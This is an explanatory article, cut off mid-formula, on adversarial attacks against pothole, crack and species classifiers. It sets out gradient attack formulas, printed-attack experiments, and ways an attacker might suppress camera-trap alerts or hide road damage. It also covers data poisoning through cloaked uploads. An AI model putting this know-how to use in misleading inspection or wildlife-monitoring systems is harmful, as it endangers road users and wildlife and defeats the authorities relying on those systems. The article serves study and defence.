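# Physical-world attacks on image classifiers for road defects and species identification

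## How road-defect and species classifiers work in the field, and where they can be misled

An image classifier is a program that assigns labels to pictures. Developers train it by feeding a neural network thousands of photographs that people have labelled and adjusting the network's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Highway authorities use classifiers to find potholes and cracks in footage from vehicles. Naturalists, ecologists and the public use them to identify plants, fungi and animals.

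These classifiers make mistakes on their own, and people can also cause mistakes deliberately. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed on purpose so that a model gives a wrong answer. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes physical attacks, which change the scene, the light or the camera before the image is recorded, from digital attacks, which change the pixels afterwards. In its stop sign example, a physical attacker sticks a pattern on the sign or puts a transparent film in front of the lens, while a digital attacker edits the stored picture.

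Researchers have run very few physical tests on road-defect or species systems. Most experiments concern traffic signs, faces, vehicles and pedestrians, so we can only infer how their results apply to a pothole detector or a wildlife camera. The strength of that inference depends on how the deployed systems work, especially who operates the camera and what happens after the model classifies an image.

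### Road cameras in use

In October 2026 West Sussex County Council, in southern England, announced a multi-year trial of dashboard cameras in eight road inspection vehicles. According to the council's *New AI technology trial aims to make West Sussex road inspections safer*, the cameras record the road as the inspector drives, and software identifies potholes, cracking, surface deterioration and faded markings. Inspectors normally spot defects from the vehicle, then stop to photograph and write them up, sometimes on busy roads. In the trial, the findings go straight into Confirm, the council's asset-management system, where inspectors review and validate them.

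Under that arrangement, an inspector can review and reject a false pothole detection, but a missed pothole leaves no entry to check. The inspector may still notice it while driving. West Sussex County Council's listed measures for judging the trial include miles inspected per shift, repeat visits, speed of reporting and inspector safety, but not the number of missed defects.

Atlanta's transport department works with a startup, Cyvl, whose vehicles combine high-resolution images with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with reflected laser light. In 95.5 WSB's *Atlanta says AI is helping cut downtown potholes by 60%* (2026), the city's transport commissioner credits the technology with a 60% drop in downtown potholes since 2024. The city also paved more than 25 miles of downtown road, so it's unclear from the figure how much of the drop came from better detection and how much from new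 asphalt.

LiDAR can help here because it measures depth, which a painted or printed pothole lacks. If Cyvl's software compares the LiDAR data with the photographs, an attack on the photographs alone might fail. This is an inference, since nobody has published such a test on this system. The city's scans happen every two years, so a physical attack would have to be in place on the day the vehicle passed. But a pothole that one scan missed could go unrecorded until the next, unless a resident or road crew reported it.

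### From a pothole to a mark on the map

*iWatchRoad* (Sahoo, Mohanty and Mishra, 2025) describes a complete system for Indian roads, which is a good example because so little of it is secret.

Sun, shade and standing water all change how dark a pothole looks. From the driver's viewpoint, a distant pothole is an indistinct dark patch, much like a shadow. At 30 miles an hour, a car moves nearly three centimetres during a 1/500-second exposure, enough to smear a fine crack that runs across the lane. The camera then compresses the video, which discards some of the faintest detail.

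The iWatchRoad software splits the video into still frames and blurs faces and number plates. It then passes the frames to a version of YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a family of fast detection models. Sahoo and colleagues trained this version on more than 7,000 frames of 640 by 640 pixels. The model draws a rectangle around each suspected pothole and attaches a confidence score. A text-reading program reads the time stamp on the frame, and the system looks up that time in a GPS log to find the location. The pothole then appears on a public map with its picture, an estimate of its severity, the road's construction date and the contractor's name.

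Resizing an image can affect its classification as much as the model does. Reducing a picture from 3,650 pixels wide to 640 shrinks a crack six pixels across to about one pixel. It would also erase the finest parts of a pattern that an attacker had laid on the road. Resizing can therefore help an attacker who relies on hiding small damage and hinder one who relies on adding small detail.

A moving camera also records each pothole more than once. At 30 frames a second and 30 miles an hour, the car advances about 45 centimetres between frames, so a camera that can detect a pothole at distances from 20 metres to 5 metres records it about 30 times. Software can combine those frames into one finding, in which case a physical attack has to work over a range of distances and angles. Wei and colleagues list distance, angle and illumination among the factors that weaken patterns that looked effective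 on a screen.

An attacker might care most about the last step in the iWatchRoad pipeline. When new dashcam footage arrives from a repaired road, the server removes the old marker and lists the pothole as fixed, without human approval in the published design. If the detector missed an unrepaired pothole on a later drive, the server could therefore list it as fixed, though nobody has tested this.

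### What the model reports

Engineers use "classifier" loosely for programs that answer quite different questions, and what counts as fooling one depends on the question. The usual public test material for road damage shows the difference. Arya, Maeda and colleagues (2022), in *RDD2022*, released 47,420 road images from six countries with four damage classes:

- D00, a longitudinal crack, which runs along the direction of travel
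- D10, a transverse crack, which runs across it
- D20, an alligator crack, a mesh of joined cracks that resembles reptile skin
- D40, a pothole

The collection remains in use, and *StripRFNet* (2025), a paper on a newer detector, describes it as the largest and most diverse public benchmark for the task. Its damage codes come from a Japanese maintenance guidebook. In the guidebook's table, as reproduced by Vishwakarma and Vennelakanti (2021) in *CNN Model & Tuning for Global Road Damage Detection*, D40 covers rutting, bumps and separation as well as potholes. The Japanese, Indian and Czech images come from phones in cars, the Norwegian ones from a pair of high-resolution cameras whose pictures were stitched together, and the American ones from Google Street View. Arya and colleagues resized the Indian images from 960 by 720 pixels to 720 by 720, which narrows every pothole to three-quarters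 of its width unless they cropped the sides.

Classification in the strict sense assigns one label, such as D40, to a whole image. Detection gives a box, a label and a score for each piece of damage, so it can report two D00 cracks and a D40 in the same frame. Segmentation labels every pixel, which gives the outline of a crack and so its length or area. Pixel labels are more precise but take more work to make, and *M2S-RoAD* (2025) observes that road datasets with pixel labels often separate only crack from background, while datasets with boxes distinguish several kinds of damage. RDD2022 uses boxes, each defined by four numbers that give the positions of its edges.

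To score a detector, researchers compare its boxes with those that people drew. The competition that Vishwakarma and Vennelakanti entered in 2020 counted a detection as correct if the label matched and the two boxes had an "intersection over union" above one half:

IoU = (area the boxes share) / (area they cover together)

A predicted box that is the right size but sits a third of its width too far to one side has an intersection over union of 2/3 divided by 4/3, or 0.5, and does not count as a correct detection. Precision is p = tp/(tp + fp) and recall is r = tp/(tp + fn), where tp, fp and fn are the numbers of correct detections, false detections and missed objects. The F1 score combines them as 2pr/(p + r).

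An attacker's two main goals correspond to those counts. A hiding attack lowers recall by making the system miss something that is there, such as a pothole. An appearing attack makes the system report something that isn't there, which lowers precision. But the benchmark's standard for a correct detection is stricter than a road crew's. A study that scored by overlap would count an attack as successful if it only shifted the predicted box sideways, even though a crew sent to that spot would still find the pothole.

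Vishwakarma and Vennelakanti discarded every box with a confidence score below 0.7, then kept the five highest-scoring boxes in each image. Under these rules, a hiding attack only has to lower a pothole's score from 0.75 to 0.65, for example. An appearing attack could also hide a real pothole by adding five higher-scoring false ones. The five-box limit suited a competition, and a council's software may not have one.

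### From an animal to an alert

A camera trap is an unattended camera that takes a picture when an animal passes. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (Fergus, 2026) describes Trap Tracker RT, a program that turns these pictures into warnings for field staff. Five organisations in Britain and Kenya use it.

The camera sends each picture by email or file transfer to a computer that the field organisation owns. The program checks for new files every ten seconds and opens a file only once it has not grown for five seconds. An early version without this second check opened a slow upload one second after it began, found no animal in the partial file and raised no alarm, accidentally producing the result that a hiding attack aims for.

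Some installations use a single model to find and name animals in one pass, while others use two models. In the two-stage version that Fergus tested, a general detector processes the picture at 1,280 pixels and draws boxes around any animals, people or vehicles. The program cuts out a padded square around each animal, and a second model classifies that square, at 224 pixels, as one of 33 kinds of sub-Saharan animal. If the result is on the project's watch-list and its confidence reaches a set level, 0.50 by default, the program emails the picture to the staff. In bench tests, the program sent the email about six seconds after the upload finished.

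An attacker could target either stage. If the detector draws no box, the species model never receives the animal's image. If the detector works, the attacker can still try to make the species model return a wrong or vaguer label. SpeciesNet, a global classifier that Fergus ran for comparison, falls back on labels such as "bovidae family" when its confidence is low, and these do not trigger a buffalo alert. An attacker who wanted to prevent an alert might therefore only need to lower the model's confidence. This is also an inference from how the system works, since the study involved no attacker.

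Usually a person reads the alert and decides what to do. At one Kenyan site, since September 2026, an email alert reporting an elephant automatically triggers a valve on the water supply to a well that the local community shares. A false detection there would trigger the valve without a ranger checking the picture first.

Species-identification apps such as iNaturalist and Pl@ntNet suggest likely species for a photograph that the user takes or picks from their phone. On iNaturalist, other members can then confirm or dispute the name. Many people now skip these apps and ask a general-purpose multimodal model, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, about the photograph. Unlike a specialist classifier, which chooses from a fixed list, a multimodal model writes its answer and may add advice about whether a mushroom is edible. It can also read lettering in the scene, so an attacker can try to mislead it with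 text, which is mostly not possible with a fixed-list classifier.

### What an attacker can reach, and what he knows

A road authority controls its own camera, so an outsider who wants to mislead the West Sussex software must change the road, the light or the camera itself, unless he breaks into the council's computers. The user of a species app supplies the image file and can attack digitally, by altering any pixel before submitting it. The many published results on digital attacks therefore apply far more directly to species apps than to council vehicles.

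Some systems don't fit either category exactly. The iWatchRoad site lets users upload their own dashcam video and GPS file, so a contributor could alter the pixels or the location before uploading. A camera trap belongs to an organisation, as a council's camera does, but it is left unattended on a tree, where a passer-by can cover, turn or remove it.

Being able to edit the image file also helps an attacker less than it might seem. Someone identifying a plant in their own garden has no reason to fool the app. The attack makes sense only when somebody else relies on the answer, such as the keeper of a wildlife database, and then a genuine photograph of the desired species taken elsewhere would work without any machine learning.

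MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), an American non-profit's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has an entry called "Physical Environment Access". It describes an attacker who influences a model "through access to wherever the data is being collected", such as a roadside. MITRE grades the technique "Demonstrated", one step below "Realized", the grade for techniques that attackers have used in real incidents. A companion entry, *Physical Countermeasures*, lists tools such an attacker might use, including printed patterns and decoys to confuse the model, and laser pointers and light bulbs to disturb the sensor.

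Attackers also differ in whether they need a particular wrong label or any wrong label. Face recognition researchers call it dodging when any wrong identity will do, and impersonation when the system must report one particular person. In species identification, dodging would mean getting a protected newt classified as anything else, and impersonation would mean getting a common newt classified as the protected one. Impersonation is generally harder because only one wrong label counts as success.

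Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attack uses full knowledge of the target, including its internal numbers, or weights. Anyone can get this knowledge for some wildlife systems, since the developers of the two-stage model that Fergus tested have published its weights. A black-box attack works without it. The attacker may query the system repeatedly and observe its answers, which is easy with a public app and nearly impossible with a camera in a council van. Or the attacker may design the attack on a substitute model and hope it transfers, meaning that it also works on the real one. Public road images and public YOLO models make it easy to obtain a substitute for a pothole detector, but it is unclear how closely it would resemble a supplier's private model. MITRE describes query-based black-box attacks as generally less effective than white-box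 ones.

Researchers usually set a limit on the attacker as well. A perturbation budget caps how far the image may change, often as a maximum change to each pixel. It suits digital attacks, which aim to leave the picture looking untouched. An adversarial patch is a visible pattern confined to one area and optimised to mislead a model wherever it appears in view. A patch can be printed, but a faint change to every pixel of a road scene can't be printed in a form that a passing camera would reliably pick up.

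### Who might gain

There seems to be no public record of a real attack on a road-defect or species classifier using adversarial examples. The motives below are possible, but the closest documented frauds used cruder methods.

A repair contractor might want to keep a bad repair from showing up in the images, especially where a public map names the contractor. FOX 2 Detroit's *Demolition contractors suspended for faking repair photos* reports that the city suspended two demolition firms over altered photos of finished work, having caught the alterations before paying. One firm called its photo a joke, and according to WXYZ's *contractors suspended after city spots fake photos*, an inspection found that the sidewalk in question was in fact complete.

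Officials can have the same motive. In Gurugram, near Delhi, the municipal corporation dismissed an assistant sanitation inspector who, ThePrint reported, had alledgedly used AI to make an illegal dumping site look clean and uploaded the image as proof that he had resolved a complaint. OECD's *Gurugram Municipal Staff Fired for AI-Driven Fraud and Misconduct* (2026) reports four dismissals and says staff had also faked GPS positions to record attendance. The false pictures in Detroit and Gurugram went to people, and neither case involved a classifier. The cases show that the motive exists and that a faked photograph is the easier tool wherever the interested party supplies the evidence.

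A resident who wants a street repaired would benefit if the classifier detected a pothole that wasn't there or judged a small one to be large. This motive is possible but weak, since most councils accept ordinary complaints. Someone could also try to waste inspectors' time by filling their queue with false detections, a tactic that MITRE lists as "chaff data" and grades no higher than "Feasible".

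A developer might not want cameras to record a protected species on a building site. Again, no documented case involves a classifier. The developer often commissions the survey and controls the land, so moving a camera would be simpler than confusing the model that classifies its images. False sightings have had consequences, though. TechRadar's *Singapore man faces 10 years in jail for creating AI crocodile image* concerns a picture that led to the closure of a reservoir. The picture was a digital fake, and nothing suggests that a classifier influenced the decision.

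Poachers have the clearest reason to defeat a camera trap. Fergus mentions case reports from Uganda and Britain in which cameras recorded poaching and prosecutions followed, so a poacher might want the detector to miss people as well as animals. The documented interference, however, is theft and vandalism, which are common in camera trapping. Theft does not always work, since some stolen cameras kept transmitting pictures of the thieves.

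## Experiments on stored images

Most research on adversarial examples uses stored images. Researchers take photographs that a classifier already labels correctly, alter the pixel values on a computer and run the classifier again. They usually have the model's weights, so most of these experiments are white-box digital attacks. The experiments cost little because they require no printing or travel, and they far outnumber physical tests.

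### How a gradient attack works

Training a model and attacking it rely on the same calculation. During training, the loss J(θ, x, y) measures how wrong the network's answer is, where θ is the weights, x is the image and y is the correct label. The training program calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and calculates how the loss would change if each pixel value changed slightly. The result is the gradient ∇ₓJ, which contains one number for every value in the image.

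In 2014 Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

The attacker runs the image through the model, computes the gradient of the loss and keeps only the sign of each number in it, which is +1 where a higher pixel value would raise the loss and −1 where a lower one would. The attacker then moves every pixel value by ε, the perturbation budget, in the direction of its sign. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale these to run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 8/255 lets each red, green or blue value move by up to 8 levels. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label replaces y with that label and subtracts the change instead of adding it.

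A linear model shows why such small changes add up. Suppose a program multiplied every input by a weight and added the results to get a score. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colours has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. If the weights have a mean absolute value of 0.01, and every input moves by 8/255 in the most harmful direction, the score shifts by

150,528 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 47

If a score above zero means "pothole" and a clear pothole scores 10, the attack lowers its score to −37, although each change is hard to see.

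Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight had a magnitude of 0.01 and a coin toss decided the direction of each change, the score would typically move by about 0.12 (0.01 × 8/255 × √150,528), nearly 400 times less than if every change pushed the score in the same direction. So a classifier can work well on grainy photographs and still fail on a change too faint to notice.

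Real networks are not linear, and the gradient at the original image is a good guide only close to that image. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Aleksander Madry and colleagues published in 2018, therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

xₜ = Π(xₜ₋₁ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ₋₁, y)))

The attack starts from a random point within the budget. Each step moves every value by α, the step size. The projection Π then brings back any value that is more than ε from the original or outside the valid range of 0 to 1. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a value needs four steps to move from its original level to the limit, and later steps can still move it back if the gradient changes sign.

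The studies below also use two other attacks. The Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) searches for a small, effective change to the image by minimising a weighted sum of two terms, one for the size of the change and one for its failure to mislead the classifier. AutoAttack combines four attacks, one of which needs only the model's output scores.

### Leaves

The published attacks closest to species identification target classifiers of crop disease. In *A Study of Adversarial Attacks and Detection on Deep Learning-Based Plant Disease Identification*, Luo, Li and Zheng (2021) took four networks already trained on general photographs and trained them further on apple leaves from PlantVillage, a public collection, to classify each leaf as healthy or as having one of three diseases. All four did very well on unaltered pictures, and Inception V3 made no mistakes on the test images. They attacked the networks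 with FGSM, PGD, CW and a version of PGD without the random start, using budgets from 0.2/255 to 4/255. Accuracy fell substantially as the budget grew. The multi-step attacks did more damage than FGSM, and VGG-16 was the most robust network.

Luo and colleagues plotted accuracy under attack as curves without listing the values, so the damage is hard to quantify. They also attacked only a random half of the test images, so a network that got every attacked leaf wrong would still score about 50%. The smallest budgets are also impractical in their scenario, where the attacker intercepts photographs on the way from a farmer's phone to a server and has to pass on an image file. The file rounds each value to a whole number, which erases a change of 0.2 of a level, though a change of one level can survive.

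The same researchers trained detectors to recognise attacked leaf images from the networks' internal activity, and the best detector was almost perfect at a budget of 1/255. It did less well on unfamiliar attacks. When it was trained only on FGSM images, its accuracy for Inception V3 fell to about 83% on one of the other attacks. None of the attacks was designed to evade the detector.

In *Multi-Scale Convolutional Reconstruction Defense Against Adversarial and Real-World Corruptions in Plant Disease*, Bappi, Shakhakarmi and colleagues used a newer network, ConvNeXt V2, to sort pepper, potato and tomato leaves into 15 classes. It labelled 98.98% of unaltered images correctly. Under a mixture of attacks (FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack at 8/255) and ordinary damage such as blur, fog and compression, its accuracy fell to 65.22%. Because that figure averages over both, it doesn't show how much of the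 drop came from the attacks.

Their defence, a second network that rebuilds the leaf image before ConvNeXt V2 classifies it, raised accuracy on the mixture to 85.64%. With the defence in place, accuracy was 84.27% under FGSM, 69.56% under PGD and 71.12% under AutoAttack. All three are below the average for the mixture, so the defended system must have done better on the ordinary damage than on the attacks. AutoAttack did less harm than PGD, which is odd because it includes two improved versions of PGD. One possible reason is that the attacks targeted the classifier alone. If so, an attacker who also accounted for the rebuilding step would do more damage.

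Bappi and colleagues cite work by You and colleagues in which a variant of FGSM raised the error rate of an undefended plant-disease classifier to 87.6%. The classifier had labelled 99.31% of unaltered images correctly.

PlantVillage pictures mostly show a single leaf against a plain background. A walker's photograph of a mushroom under a hedge is harder to classify, even without an attack. These studies did not test a species classifier, but one would probably be no better at resisting the same attacks.

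### Flowers and pets

CLIP is a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million images and their captions. It turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and does the same for a sentence such as "a photo of a foxglove". To classify a picture, it computes the cosine similarity between the picture's embedding f(x) and the embedding g(t) of each candidate sentence:

s = f(x) · g(t) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖g(t)‖)

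CLIP takes the label from the sentence most similar to the image. Anyone can therefore make a rough flower classifier by giving CLIP a list of flower names, without training anything.

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, attacked CLIP on 16 public image collections, including Oxford Pets, which covers cat and dog breeds, and Flowers102. They used ten steps of PGD with full knowledge of CLIP's weights. They also proposed a test-time defence, which works on each image as it arrives without changing the weights. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) later improved on this defence in *Diversifying Counterattacks*. The table gives the percentage of images that CLIP labelled correctly.

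| Condition | Pets | Flowers | Average of 16 collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 87.44 | 65.46 | 61.51 |
| Attack at 1/255, no defence | 1.04 | 1.14 | 2.70 |
| Attack at 1/255, defence by Xing and colleagues | 57.87 | 39.14 | 39.17 |
| Attack at 4/255, no defence | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Attack at 4/255, defence by Xing and colleagues | 24.64 | 13.60 | 20.63 |
| Attack at 4/255, defence by Jiang and colleagues | 46.52 | 27.99 | 31.02 |

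An attack that changed each pixel value by at most 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, made CLIP wrong about almost every pet. When Xing and colleagues instead added random noise of up to 4/255 to unattacked pet photographs, accuracy only went from 87.44% to 87.41%. The linear example predicts this difference between attacks and random noise.

The defence relies on the fact that a little random noise moves the embedding of an attacked image less than that of a normal one. It adds noise to each incoming picture and measures how far the embedding moves. If the embedding moves by at least a fifth of its own length, the defence treats the picture as normal and leaves it unchanged. Otherwise it uses PGD to alter the picture so that the embedding moves as far as possible from where it started, to try to get it out of the region where the attacker put it. Jiang and colleagues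 added a random sideways component to each PGD step so that the defence tries a wider range of directions.

Both defences make CLIP somewhat less accurate on unattacked images. To counter the stronger attack, Xing and colleagues raised the number of steps from two to five, and accuracy on unattacked pet images dropped to 64.70%. The later method kept it at 74.05%, and lowered accuracy on flower images by only about one percentage point.

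Xing and colleagues tested their defence against an attacker who knew the model's weights but not that a defence was running. They acknowledge that earlier test-time defences failed once attackers designed around them, and they discuss how someone might do the same to theirs. The defended figures in the table are therefore best read as CLIP's performance against an attacker unaware of the defence. This limit does not apply to the undefended figures, but they are for CLIP with a typed list of names, not the specialist models in species apps.

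### Structural damage and crack maps

Published attacks on crack or pothole classifiers are hard to find. Champneys, Green and colleagues (2021) attacked a damage detector in *On the vulnerability of data-driven structural health monitoring models to adversarial attack*, but the detector used vibration signals, not images. Their data came from a three-storey laboratory structure at Los Alamos National Laboratory. A shaker drove its base, sensors recorded the acceleration of each floor, and a bumper between two floors simulated damage. A small neural network used 1,640 numbers describing the vibration to identify which of 17 states the structure was in. It classified 98.60% of 500 test cases correctly and mistook no damaged structure for an undamaged one.

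For the white-box attack, the researchers trained a second network to alter signals so that the classifier would confuse damaged and healthy cases. The classifier then missed 99.58% of the damaged cases and flagged every healthy one as damaged. The researchers penalised large changes during training instead of setting a fixed perturbation budget, and judged by eye whether the altered signals still resembled the originals. A black-box version also caused errors in nearly every case, but its altered signals looked more like the false state than the true one, and the researchers thought them unlikely to fool a human observer. The experiment is evidence that damage classifiers have the same weakness as image classifiers, but it has no bearing on what a road camera records.

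The more useful evidence comes from segmentation, since engineers often map cracks by labelling every pixel. Several groups had reported segmentation models that resisted attack after adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked images so that it learns to classify them correctly. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024), Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity retested these models with ten attacks at a budget of 8/255 and kept the most damaging result for each image.

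The models trained on an equal mix of attacked and normal images failed almost completely under the combined attacks. On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes filmed from a car, one model's share of correctly labelled pixels fell from 92.80% to 0.01%. On PASCAL VOC, a general image collection, the share for its counterpart fell from 91.42% to zero.

The choice of attack greatly affected the results. Halmosi and colleagues also scored each image by intersection over union, the overlap between the predicted and true regions, which road-damage competitions use for boxes. On Cityscapes, one supposedly robust model averaged 49.63% on normal images. An older attack with a small step size reduced this only to 45.29%, and a researcher who tested nothing else would have called the model robust. One of the new attacks reduced it to 0.64%.

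Models trained only on attacked images kept some real resistance, mainly for large objects. The best came from Croce and colleagues. The researchers scored one version in two ways. Attacks cut its overlap from 72.09% to 32.79% with the pixels of all images pooled, but from 74.07% to 13.20% with each image scored separately and the scores averaged. Large objects dominate the pooled score because they have the most pixels. In the example pictures, the attacks erased small birds completely but left much of a large one.

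These collections contain no labelled cracks, but the finding about small objects is worrying for crack maps. Thin cracks might vanish as easily as small birds did, though this is an inference. A test on a crack model would have to score the cracks separately, because a crack 5 pixels wide that runs the full width of a 640 by 640 image covers under 0.8% of it. A model that missed the whole crack but got everything else right would still label more than 99% of the pixels correctly.

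### Crack classifiers and confidence

Software that reports a confidence with each answer lets an authority decide what a person should check. That works only if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that of all the answers given with 80% confidence, about 80% are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap in each bin between stated confidence and actual accuracy:

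ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total.

In *Attack-inspired Calibration Loss for Calibrating Crack Recognition* (2025), Chen, Chen and colleagues measured the calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, of five published crack classifiers. The error ranged from 8.78 to 10.4 percentage points on SDNET2018, a set of 56,000 pictures of bridge decks, walls and pavements, and from 5.98 to 7.21 on BRIDGE2024, their own collection of drone pictures of bridges. Image classifiers are usually overconfident, but the crack classifiers were overconfident on some pictures and underconfident on others. Chen and colleagues attribute the overconfident errors to textured backgrounds and the underconfident correct answers to the varied shapes of cracks.

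Suppose a council sends a picture to an inspector only when the model's confidence is below 90%. If the model answers "no crack" with 95% confidence on 10,000 pictures, the council would expect about 500 missed cracks. If only 85% of those answers are right, the model has missed 1,500, and no inspector sees any of them. When the model is underconfident, inspectors spend time on pictures that it got right, or a program with a fixed cut-off discards real cracks.

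An attacker could exploit a rule that sends only low-confidence answers for review. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so it tends to produce wrong answers with high confidence, which the review would miss. Better calibration on normal pictures would not necessarily help, since it may not carry over to attacked ones.

Chen and colleagues used attacks to improve a crack classifier's confidence estimates. For each picture, they counted how many PGD steps it took to change the classifier's answer, up to five. Answers that changed after few steps were more often wrong, so the researchers trained the model to be less confident about them. With a ResNet-50 network, the calibration error on BRIDGE2024 was 2.10, well below that of the existing classifiers. On SDNET2018, the collection that includes pavements, it was still 7.80. The attacks changed values inside the network just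 before its final layer, not the pixels, so the results do not show that any altered photograph would have the same effect.

For several classifiers, the study reports an accuracy higher than both the share of cracks found and the share of sound surfaces correctly classified. This is impossible under the usual definitions, because accuracy is a weighted average of those two shares, so the accuracy figures warrant some caution.

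### Cloaked photographs on iNaturalist

Some artists run their pictures through Glaze or Nightshade, programs from the University of Chicago that make faint changes intended to spoil the pictures as training data for image generators. Wildlife photographers have begun to consider doing the same. Gustaf asked on iNaturalist's forum, in *AI Poisoning on iNat photos*, whether photographs altered this way would harm the site's own species model. Such uploads could carry deliberate digital changes into a deployed system, even though these users don't intend to fool iNaturalist.

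Another member tried Glaze on one photograph of a black-tailed deer. At the default setting, the model's first suggestion was still the deer, but the lower suggestions changed slightly in content and order. At the highest setting, the cloak left a visible marbled texture, and the first suggestion was still the deer. A third member compared an original photograph with recompressed copies and a copy from an older cloaking tool. The first three suggestions were the same for all of them, and the order of the rest varied a little. Because recompression alone can change the order of the lower suggestions, the changes in the deer's list are weak evidence that Glaze itself had an effect.

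One easily recognised deer is a very small sample. Glaze is also a poor test of the iNaturalist model's weaknesses, because its makers designed it against image generators. The results for CLIP suggest that a gradient attack on the model itself could fool it far more effectively.

Cloaked pictures might matter more in training. iNaturalist trains its model on photographs that users upload, so cloaked ones could change what the model learns, an effect researchers call data poisoning. The member who tested the deer suggested that if many photographers cloaked their pictures of snow leopards, the model might learn to associate the cloak's texture with that species, and then label a cloaked picture of an ordinary leopard as a snow leopard. Species with few photographs would presumably be most exposed, because a handful of uploads would make up a large share of their examples. Other members expected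 less trouble, since iNaturalist's model recognises images and does not generate them. Nobody in the discussion had trained a model on cloaked pictures to test this. The site's rules already exclude most manipulated images, but the members were unsure whether a cloaked photograph counts as one.

### From the file to the camera

A successful attack on a stored image proves that the model misclassifies some picture within a known distance of a normal one. For CLIP, such pictures lie within one colour level of nearly every pet photograph. A failed attack proves much less, because a stronger attack might succeed.

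Neither result shows that anyone could produce the wrong answer through a camera. PGD sets each of the 150,528 values in a small picture separately, including those for the sky and the verge, usually after the program has resized the photograph. Someone at the roadside can change only the part of the picture that paint or a printed sheet covers. The values also shift with every frame as the vehicle moves, and the camera loses some of the detail in any fine pattern before the image reaches the model.

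Someone who edits an image file before submitting it to a species app avoids these limits, but the edits must still work after any resizing and compression the app applies.

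## Experiments with printed and placed objects

The simplest way to test whether a digital attack still works through a camera is to print the altered image, photograph the print and run the classifier on the photograph. Researchers at Google and OpenAI did this in 2016. Later groups put stickers on road signs, 3D-printed whole objects and designed patterns for the road surface.

### Photographs of printed attacks

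In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, many of them animals. They used the model's weights to alter images, printed the originals and the altered versions on an office printer, and photographed the printouts with a phone held roughly square to the page in ordinary indoor light. A program used QR codes in the corners of each sheet to cut out every picture and straighten it to the size of the original file. Each experiment used 102 randomly chosen images.

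The experiment compared the one-step attack FGSM with two attacks that take many small steps. One multi-step attack accepts any wrong label, and the other aims for the label that the classifier considers least likely, such as "aeroplane" for a dog. The table gives the percentage of images that the classifier labelled correctly. The last column covers only the altered images that fooled the classifier as files, and gives the percentage that it labelled correctly once they were photographed.

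| Attack | Budget | Photos of unaltered prints | Altered files | Photos of altered prints | Attacks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 16/255 | 79.8 | 36.3 | 36.4 | 12.5 |
| FGSM | 4/255 | 72.5 | 33.3 | 52.9 | 46.7 |
| Multi-step, any wrong label | 16/255 | 72.9 | 28.4 | 49.0 | 40.4 |
| Multi-step, any wrong label | 4/255 | 63.7 | 12.7 | 48.0 | 52.4 |
| Multi-step, least likely label | 16/255 | 71.1 | 1.0 | 60.0 | 72.2 |
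| Multi-step, least likely label | 4/255 | 76.8 | 9.8 | 75.8 | 90.3 |

The least-likely-label attack caused the most errors on digital image files but the fewest on photographs of printed images. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, the classifier did about as well on photographs of this attack's images as on photographs of unaltered prints. FGSM, the simplest of the three attacks, was almost as effective on photographs as on files at a limit of 16/255.

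Kurakin and colleagues suggest that multi-step attacks rely on subtler changes, which printing and photography easily destroy. Another of their experiments supports this. They selected images that the attack had turned into confident errors, expecting these to survive better. Instead, for the multi-step attack with any wrong label at 16/255, the selection raised the share of attacks lost from 40.4% to 60.0%.

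They also tested some of the distortions separately on 1,000 image files. Changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the FGSM attacks and of the multi-step attacks in which any wrong label counted as success. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid far more, up to 80–90% of multi-step attacks.

These were easy conditions for an attacker. The pages lay still, the phone was close, and the program corrected the perspective. The attack also covered the entire picture, including the background.

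### Why fine patterns fade

Suppose that an attack moves every pixel up or down by the same amount, and that a camera averages each block of four neighbouring pixels into one. If the directions are random, there are 16 equally likely combinations. In two of them all four changes agree, and the full change survives. In eight, three changes oppose one, which leaves half. In the other six, the changes cancel out. The mean size of the remaining change, as a fraction of the original, is

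(2 × 1 + 8 × 0.5 + 6 × 0) / 16 = 0.375

On average, 37.5% of the change survives, so a change of 8 levels shrinks to 3. Averaging 16 pixels leaves about 20%. Reducing a road picture from 3,650 pixels wide to 640 merges about 32 pixels into one, which leaves 14%, or about one level out of 8.

In real attack patterns, unlike random ones, neighbouring pixels often change in the same direction, so the loss is usually smaller than this. A pattern made of uniform areas much larger than the block loses almost nothing. Attacks designed for cameras therefore tend to use large, bold shapes that anyone can see.

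### Designing one pattern for many views

An attacker can also plan for the camera. Instead of optimising a pattern for one image, he optimises it for its average effect over many simulated views, which might be near or far, tilted, bright or dim. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, called this method expectation over transformation. It searches for the altered appearance x′ that maximises

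E over t in T of [ log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ · ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂ ]

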